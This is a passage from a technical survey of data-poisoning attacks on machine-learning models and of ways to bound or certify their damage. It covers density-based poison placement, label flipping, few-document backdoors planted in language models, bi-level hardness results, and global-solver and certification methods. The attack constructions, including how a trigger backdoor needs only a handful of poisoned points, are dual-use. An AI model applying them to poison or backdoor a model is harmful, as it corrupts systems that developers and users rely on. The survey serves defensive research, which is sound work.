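Two simple rules for choosing which labels to flip, which ignore how trees train, finished within seconds but did less damage. The better one lowered the score on Musk2 to 0.49. On the same dataset, the faster version of Timber did more damage than the full version, so the full greedy search hadn't found the worst set of flips. Timber also doesn't extend easily to boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so one flip can affect the whole sequence.

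### The Hammer and the Nut

With all of these methods, the attacker still tries to predict or measure what training will do. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether someone attacking a linear classifier needs to consider training. Their heuristic places a poison point where examples of one class are most concentrated and labels it as another class.

To measure concentration, they estimate the density of the chosen class by adding up a bell-shaped bump around each of its examples $x_i$:

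$$P(x_p) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_p - x_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between examples. They also restrict the poison to weighted sums of a few randomly chosen examples, so the attack adjusts only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and thirty for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values. The attack does use gradient ascent, but only on the density. It never trains the victim's model and doesn't need the victim's training data, only similar data.

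In the running example, the clean data are most concentrated at $x = 1$, so the heuristic puts the poison at $(1, -1)$. This gives a loss of 1.00, or 71% of the maximum, and requires no training runs.

Cinà and colleagues tested linear SVMs and logistic regression on two pairs of MNIST digits, with 400 training images each, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300 each. They compared the heuristic with gradient attacks on the nested problem, with poison making up as much as 20% of the training data. On MNIST, the heuristic did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. The CIFAR-10 results were similar. The table shows how long each attack took to produce the largest amount of poison against strongly regularised models.

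| Model and data | Nested attack | Density heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

The nested attacks are local gradient searches, although the paper describes them as solving the bi-level problem exactly. No heuristic could beat an exact solution on the attacker's own objective, so when the heuristic does more damage, the most likely explanation is that the gradient search stopped at a poor solution. The experiments show that this heuristic can replace those particular solvers at high budgets and on small datasets, but they don't rule out that the best possible poison would do more damage. On the full MNIST data, gradient cancelling did several times as much damage to logistic regression as older nested attacks with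 the same 3% budget.

The heuristic also relies on the model being linear. A straight boundary can't separate a mislabelled point from the cluster around it, so training has to trade off error on that point against error on the cluster. A more flexible model can put a small region around the point in its own class and classify everything else as before. Cinà and colleagues left testing such models to future work.

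### Goals that need little optimisation

Whether an attacker needs optimisation depends largely on the attacker's goal. Souly and colleagues didn't optimise the 250 documents that planted backdoors in their language models. They also found that the attack's success in fine-tuning depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

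A small extension of the running example suggests why backdoors can be so easy. Give the learner a second input $z$, the trigger, which is zero in all the clean data, and a weight $v$ for it with the penalty $v^2$. The attacker adds $n$ points with $x = 0$, $z = 1$ and the label $-1$. The learner then minimises $n(v+1)^2 + v^2$, which gives

$$v = -\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Nine points bring $v$ to $-0.9$, whether there are ten clean points or ten million, because no clean point contradicts the poison.

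Lowering accuracy is different, because the poison has to outweigh the clean data. If a share $\epsilon$ of the points are at $(1,-1)$ and the rest are at $(1,1)$, the slope fitted without a penalty is $1 - 2\epsilon$ and the clean loss is $4\epsilon^2$. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore gives a clean loss of 0.0004.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that this quadratic pattern is typical when the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined optimum. In that setting, better poison increases the constant in front of $\epsilon^2$, but the damage still shrinks quickly as the budget falls. When they pretrained language models on randomly corrupted data, the damage followed a power law with a fractional exponent that changed with model size and training time. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.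 They also didn't optimise the poison, so the results don't show how much damage optimised poison could do at the same share.

Simple poison doesn't guarantee a useful backdoor either. Souly and colleagues studied only narrow behaviours and didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training and work better in larger models, but that success depended heavily on the poison's design.

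### A cheap attack on accuracy?

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, report an attack that suggests lowering accuracy may also be easy. They added 200 synthetic images with the same label to the 60,000 MNIST training images, an increase of 0.33%. After five passes through the data, a fully connected network's accuracy was about 86–88% for most choices of label, compared with 96% when it was trained on clean data.

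The attack targets ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and stop learning if they do so for every training example. Li and colleagues first put a separate copy of the network into a state meant to make this more likely. They then use gradient matching to create images that affect training in a similar way to real images in that state. The attack avoids the nested problem but still uses gradients.

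Li and colleagues compared their poison only with clean training, not with 200 random images, 200 mislabelled digits or an existing attack, so the experiment can't show that the special construction matters. They ran each condition once, with the same random seed. All ten single-label conditions have 60,200 images, so they may well share their starting weights and shuffling order, and nine similar results out of ten may not be independent. Some conditions recovered within the five passes. When Li and colleagues added 2,000 poison images with all ten labels, accuracy returned to roughly the clean level.

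A network that failed to learn one of the ten digits would also lose about ten points of accuracy. That may have happened here, but the paper gives only overall accuracy, so this is a guess. If the result holds up, it would be remarkable, since TGDA lowered a similar network's accuracy by only 1.5 points with nine times as much poison. A simple first check would be to run the experiment repeatedly, with 200 ordinary images as a control.

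### The case for heuristics, and its limit

For many purposes a heuristic is the better tool. It can run in seconds, needs less knowledge of the victim, and may do more damage than a nested attack with a poor solver. A developer can show that a backdoor is possible with one simple attack that works. A real attacker has no reason to search for the most damaging poison if a weaker one achieves the goal.

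But a heuristic can't show what the worst case is. Souly and colleagues' 100 documents didn't plant a backdoor, but 100 better-chosen ones might. Nested gradient attacks have the same weakness when they stop at a local maximum.

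## Can the worst attack be found exactly, or at least bounded?

An attack that someone has found sets only a lower limit on the possible damage. To show that a model is robust, a defender needs a dual bound, a number that no poison within the budget can exceed. The worst case lies between the two:

$$\text{best attack found} \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \text{dual bound}.$$

We can't learn anything about the right-hand side from failed attacks, no matter how many there are. A weak attack in 2017 made one deep network look resilient, but a better attack in 2025 did much more damage to a different deep network.

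A rough dual bound can be easy to get. In the running example, a learner that kept $w = 0$ would have a training loss of $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$, wherever the poison was. Training minimizes this loss, so the trained model's training loss is at most 2. The clean loss is part of that total, and the rest can't be negative, so no poison point can push the clean loss above 2. This bound is 43% higher than the true worst case of 1.40. If the clean loss an attack achieves equals a dual bound, the attack is provably the worst one.

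### How hard is the problem in general?

Researchers have known since the 1980s that bi-level problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. A small construction shows why. Let the outer player choose numbers $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the inner player make each $y_i$ as large as possible subject to $y_i \le x_i$ and $y_i \le 1 - x_i$. The reply is $y_i = \min(x_i, 1-x_i)$, which is zero only if $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. Now let the outer player minimise $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ subject to

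$$3x_1 + 5x_2 + 8x_3 = 11.$$

The minimum is zero only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-hard, and a fast method for all linear bi-level problems would solve it. Making the inner problem strongly convex doesn't help, because the inner player's replies stay the same if it minimises $(y_i - 1)^2$ instead, under the same constraints.

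Non-convex inner problems are worse. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove that smooth bi-level problems are as hard as minimising almost any function, including functions with infinitely many jumps. Even a convex inner problem can cause jumps if it isn't strongly convex. For example, a learner that minimises $-xw$ over $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ jumps from $w = -1$ to $w = 1$ as $x$ goes from negative to positive.

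They also prove that bi-level problems built from polynomials of degree five or less are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, one level above NP. A "yes" to an NP question has a proof that is quick to check, such as the subset $\{3, 8\}$. A typical question one level up is whether some total between 8 and 11 can't be reached with 3, 5 and 8. The answer is yes, because 9 can't be reached, but checking that means ruling out every subset. Similarly, when the victim's loss is non-convex, an attacker checking what a given poison does has to show that no other parameters fit the data better than the ones training is supposed to return.

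These theorems are about the hardest cases in a class, so they don't show that any particular poisoning problem is hard. The example with three numbers can be solved by hand in seconds. Narrower classes of bi-level problems can also be easy even though bi-level problems are hard in general, and one label-flipping problem below is an example. Finally, the theorems are about finding an attack that is guaranteed to be the best, and a good attack may be much easier to find.

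Bolte and colleagues also assume that the learner finds a global minimum, but real neural network training runs for a fixed number of steps and returns whatever it reaches. An attacker who knows the random choices made in training can therefore check a poison by training once. This removes the extra level of difficulty, though it doesn't make the best poison easy to find.

### From two levels to one

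For any convex learner without constraints, the zero-slope equation can replace the inner problem, as it did for ridge regression with categories. The trained weight becomes one more unknown, and the running example turns into

$$\max_{x,\,w}\; (w-1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (2 + x^2)\,w + x = 1, \quad -3 \le x \le 3.$$

Learners with constraints need the full KKT conditions instead. Either way, the nesting is gone and nothing has been approximated.

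This problem is still non-convex because the product $x^2w$ makes the solutions of the equation form a curve. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.667)$ are on the curve, but their midpoint, $(0, 0.333)$, is not, because the trained weight at $x = 0$ is 0.5.

### Branch and bound

A global solver handles the products by giving each one its own name. With $s = x \cdot x$ and $q = s \cdot w$, the equation becomes $2w + q + x = 1$, which is linear. The solver then replaces the two products by inequalities that every genuine product satisfies. Suppose $s$ lies between $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $w$ between $w_1$ and $w_2$. Then $(s - s_1)(w - w_1)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower limit on $q$. The other three corners give three more limits:

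$$q \ge s_1 w + w_1 s - s_1 w_1, \qquad q \ge s_2 w + w_2 s - s_2 w_2,$$
$$q \le s_2 w + w_1 s - s_2 w_1, \qquad q \le s_1 w + w_2 s - s_1 w_2.$$

These are the McCormick inequalities. The value they allow for the product can differ from the true product by up to a quarter of the area of the box, $(s_2 - s_1)(w_2 - w_1)/4$, so the maximum error falls as the box shrinks. Here, the earlier bound for ridge regression gives $|w| \le 0.71$.

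In the running example the weight is always below 1, so the clean loss is highest when $w$ is lowest. Minimising $w$ under the linear inequalities is a linear program, which a solver can solve quickly. Since every real poison satisfies the inequalities, the resulting clean loss is a valid dual bound. If the bound is too loose, the solver splits the range of $x$ and repeats the calculation on each part. The table assumes that a local search has already found the attack with a loss of 1.40.

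| Range of $x$ | Dual bound | True maximum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 2.52 | 1.40 | split |
| −3 to 0 | 1.34 | 0.405 | discard |
| 0 to 3 | 2.52 | 1.40 | split |
| 0 to 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.25 | split |
| 1.5 to 3 | 2.06 | 1.40 | split |

One split lets the solver discard the whole left half, including the local maximum at $-3$ where gradient ascent got stuck. This works only because the solver has already found a strong attack. If its best attack so far had a loss of 0.405, it would have to keep splitting the left half too. After the splits shown, the overall bound is 2.06, which is looser than the bound of 2 from the one-line argument, but further splits would bring it down toward 1.40.

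The number of boxes stays small with one poison coordinate, but halving the range of each of 20 coordinates just once gives about a million. Solvers avoid searching most of these boxes by discarding large ones early, which depends on tight bounds.

### Logistic regression

In November 2026 Costa and colleagues tried to find provably optimal attacks on logistic regression. This problem has an extra source of non-convexity. The loss on a point is $\phi(\theta) = \ln(1 + e^{\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the model's score for the point, with the sign chosen so that a positive $\theta$ means a wrong prediction. The point pulls on the model with a strength equal to the slope of this loss,

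$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve, so the zero-slope condition contains one non-convex equation for every training point, clean or poisoned.

Their reformulation removes all of these equations at once. It uses the convex conjugate of the loss, $\phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\ln\alpha + (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. For any $\theta$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta \ge 0,$$

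and the left-hand side is zero only if $\alpha$ is on the S-shaped curve. At $\theta = 0$, for example, the correct $\alpha$ is 0.5, which gives $0.693 - 0.693 = 0$, while $\alpha = 0.8$ gives $0.693 - 0.500 = 0.193$.

The product $\alpha\theta$ is not convex, but the sum of these products over all training points is known. Multiplying the zero-slope condition by the weights shows that it equals $-2\lambda\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the squared penalty. The sum of all the left-hand sides is therefore

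$$\sum_i \big[\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\big] + 2\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

which is convex. Costa and colleagues require it to be at most zero. Since none of its parts can be negative, every part must then be exactly zero, and each $\alpha_i$ has to be on its curve. A single convex inequality does the work of all the S-shaped equations. The same identities turn the attacker's objective into a concave function, which is the convenient shape for maximisation.

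The poison features $x_k$ still appear in the zero-slope condition multiplied by $\alpha_k$. Treating the product $h_k = \alpha_k x_k$ as the unknown makes that condition linear. The only non-convex constraints left are

$$\alpha_k\theta_k = \pm\, w^{\top}h_k,$$

one for each poison point. They consist entirely of products of two variables, the kind that McCormick inequalities handle. But there are many of them. With a 20% budget, the spam data give about 16,000.

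Costa and colleagues' local searches, which produced the drops in accuracy reported earlier, took less than a second on seven of the eight datasets and usually 8 to 10 seconds on the spam data. Raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the drop in accuracy on the banknote data from 13 to 29 percentage points, the largest drop in the study. On the spam data, the drop in accuracy barely changed, although the clean loss that the attacker maximises rose from about 908 to 998.

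They then ran SCIP, an open-source global solver, with a limit of one hour per problem. It did not prove an attack optimal in any of the 128 runs, which covered every combination of eight datasets, four budgets, two formulations and two sets of limits on the variables. The table shows the clean loss at a 5% budget. The "simple bound" is a formula that, like the bound of 2 above, comes from comparing the trained model with one whose weights are all zero.

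| Dataset | Best attack found | Simple bound | New formulation's bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62% |
| Colleges | 102.5 | 170.5 | 126.1 | 23% |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 | 18% |
| Glass | 33.4 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 9% |
| Spam | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6% |
| Stock market | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4% |

Across all budgets, the new formulation left gaps of 4% to 78%. The older formulation, which keeps the S-shaped equations, never gave a better bound than the simple one. On the biopsy data, SCIP's own bound for the older formulation was 3,017, or 662 with tighter limits on the variables.

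A small gap between the attack and the bound doesn't always mean the certificate is good. The stock-market model, which predicts whether an index will rise, was right only 51% of the time before any attack. A model that gives every day a 50% chance would have a clean loss of about 260, so the attack and the bound are close because the model had little predictive ability to damage.

The bounds also allow much more harm than anyone has demonstrated. A misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the biopsy bound of 73.8 permits up to 106 errors among the 205 training points. The local attacks with the same budget lowered test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The harm from the worst attack could be almost anywhere between these, so we can't tell from either number whether the biopsy model is robust.

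Strictly speaking, the bounds apply to a slightly restricted problem, because Costa and colleagues kept every $\alpha$ at least $10^{-8}$ away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They also fixed the penalty at $\lambda = 1$, so the bounds don't cover a developer who re-tunes it, as the defender in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments did.

### Were the local attacks nearly optimal?

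In all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, SCIP with the older formulation and tight limits found an attack within about 0.02 of the best that any of the four set-ups found. Runs with the new formulation sometimes found no attack within the hour, or one up to 6% weaker, but they often reached almost the same loss. If many much better attacks existed, some of these runs would probably have found them.

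These runs compare SCIP with itself, however, and the published numbers allow only a rough comparison with the separate local solver. On the spam data, the local solver's attacks averaged about 908 at a 5% budget and 998 at 20%, over five splits. SCIP's best attacks on one of those splits reached 913 and 999.

Both comparisons suggest that the local attacks were good, but searches can agree without having found the worst attack. In the running example, gradient searches that start at $-1$ and $-2$ both reach a loss of 0.405, which is not the maximum. Different formulations of one problem have the same local maxima, so a solver that improves its attacks by local search can end at the same one each time.

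The gaps don't show that the attacks were poor either. In the running example, the initial dual bound is 2.52 and the initial attack achieves 1.40, a gap of 80%, even though that attack is already the best possible. Costa and colleagues' results suggest that loose bounds are a large part of the problem. Extra preprocessing greatly narrowed the limits on the weights and on the clean points' scores, but it barely changed the limits on the poison points' scores, which are the scores that appear in the remaining products. The new formulation's dual bounds also changed little.

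For linear regression, Şuvak and colleagues (2026) also turned the nested problem into a single-level one, in which the attacker chooses the poison features to maximise the squared error on the clean data. According to Costa and colleagues, their attacks did more damage than those of an earlier benchmark algorithm. But Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out that they solved the problem only to local optimality, so the damage from these attacks is also only a lower bound on the worst case. Using a squared loss removes the S-shaped curve from the problem, but the products of data and parameters remain.

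### A bound from the training loss

A defender doesn't need to find the worst attack to limit its damage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the argument that gave the bound of 2, but choose the comparison model more carefully. The trained model's total loss can't exceed that of any other model $\theta$ on the same data. If the attacker adds a share $\epsilon$ of poison to the clean data, and the defender accepts only points in a set $\mathcal{F}$, then the average clean loss is at most

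$$U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $L_c(\theta)$ is the comparison model's average loss on clean data. The attacker's choice of a whole dataset has become a search for the single point that this one model fits worst. Every $\theta$ gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the one with the lowest $U$. For a convex loss this is a convex problem.

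In the running example, $w = 0$ is already the best comparison model, so the bound stays at 2. It exceeds 1.40 because it includes the poison's own loss. At $x = 1$, the trained model's total loss reaches 2, and half of it comes from the poison point. The bound is tight when the trained model fits the poison well, because the clean points then account for nearly all of the loss.

The algorithm alternates between finding the point that the current model fits worst and updating the model. The points it collects form an attack. For convex losses, the training loss this attack causes approaches the bound as the number of poison points grows. One run therefore gives both a dual bound and an attack to compare it with.

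The experiments used SVMs and a defence that discards points too far from the centre of their class. When the defence knew the true centres, Steinhardt and colleagues certified that adding 30% poison could raise the error to at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7, and at most 10% on images of dogs and fish. None of their attacks raised the error above 4%. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

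The same defence did much worse on film reviews, where 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filter. The bound was also well above what the attack achieved. The algorithm allowed fractional word counts when it computed the bound, but a real review can only contain whole words.

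These guarantees are approximate because they assume that test loss is close to training loss on clean data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter. They also cover only the defence they were computed for. If the defender estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, the attacker can move the centres and then place points that the original filter would have rejected. This raised the error on the digits to 40% with 30% poison, though the digits were still safe with 5% or less.

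The argument fails at its first step for a neural network, because training may stop at a poor local minimum where the total loss is higher than the comparison model's. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to cause this.

### Exact certificates for labels

When the attacker can only flip labels, the products that trouble global solvers become harmless. Suppose a label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$, and a learner's variable $\alpha$ is between 0 and $C$. The McCormick inequalities for $z = \alpha y$ are

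$$-\alpha \le z \le \alpha, \qquad \alpha - C(1-y) \le z \le C(1+y) - \alpha.$$

When $y = 1$, the inequalities allow only $z = \alpha$, and when $y = -1$, they allow only $z = -\alpha$. They are exact whenever one factor is at an end of its range, and a label is always at one end of its range.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to certify neural networks. It treats an infinitely wide network trained with a hinge-type loss as an equivalent SVM that measures similarity with the network's neural tangent kernel. It then replaces the SVM with its KKT conditions and every product with equivalent linear inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers handle much better than a program with products. If the optimum shows that no allowed set of label flips changes a prediction, that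 prediction is certified; otherwise, the solution contains flips that change it.

The table shows results for two classes of papers in the Cora-ML citation network, with 20 labelled papers. The attacker chooses one set of flips for all test papers. Each entry gives the percentage of predictions that are guaranteed to stay the same, meaning that at least this share is unchanged whichever set the attacker chooses.

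| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86 | 56 | 47 |
| The same with linear activations | 89 | 63 | 50 |
| Ordinary network that ignores citations | 66 | 44 | 40 |

An attacker who can choose different flips for each paper can change more predictions than one who must use the same flips for all of them. Four flips would be enough to change any single prediction if they could be chosen separately for each paper. When the same four flips must be used for all papers, more than 40% of the predictions made by the graph networks in the study survive. The share certified to survive hardly falls between three and six flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why.

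The program needs three binary variables per labelled example, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it can't handle more than a few hundred labels. For networks of finite width, the guarantee is only approximate, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* removes the size limit by choosing an easier learner. In the SVM, $C$ caps how strongly one training point can influence the model. If $C is low enough, every $\alpha$ value equals $C$ whatever the labels are, so there is no inner problem left to solve. The prediction becomes a weighted vote of the training labels. This makes the greedy attack mentioned earlier optimal, because it flips the heaviest supporting votes first. Suppose the votes are 3, 3, 2 and −1, which total 7. Flipping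 one 3 leaves a total of 1, and flipping both leaves −5, so the smallest successful attack needs two flips.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions against 1,000 label flips (2% of the training set), while an earlier approach certified none against more than 500. The earlier approach splits the data among many separately trained models and takes a vote, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. It works for ordinary networks, but it certifies only the ensemble, and its guarantee assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote.

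The CIFAR-10 learner was very simple, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and linear activations. Its inputs were image features that another network had learned without labels, and the attacker couldn't influence those features. The low cap makes the learner more robust but can also reduce its accuracy on clean data. We can therefore infer little from the certificate about a standard network trained from raw pixels.

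### Following every training step

Ordinary gradient training may not reach an optimum, so a certificate for it can't depend on reaching one. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) instead bound the parameters during training. They keep a range that contains the weights for every allowed poison, and update it at each step.

In the running example with a step size of 0.05, one training step is

$$w_{t+1} = \big(0.8 - 0.1x^2\big)\,w_t + 0.1(1-x).$$

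For $x$ between $-3$ and $3$, the factor in front of $w_t$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.8$, and the last term is between $-0.2$ and $0.4$. Starting from $w = 0$ and using only these ranges gives the following limits:

| Training steps | Lowest possible weight | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −0.49 | 0.98 |
| many | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| true range after full training | −0.18 | 0.68 |

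The final range is about three and a half times too wide, and it shows only that the clean loss is at most 4. The range is so wide because the calculation allows the attacker to move the poison point at every step, which gives the attacker much more power than a real poisoner, whose point stays fixed.

Here the range at least settles, because each step shrinks earlier differences. Training a neural network doesn't reliably shrink them, so the range can keep growing. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports that Sosnin and colleagues' bounds become meaningless within a few training iterations, especially with many classes, and that they tested only small networks. This is a competitor's assessment, though the same paper also uses these bounds to certify ensembles of finite-width networks.
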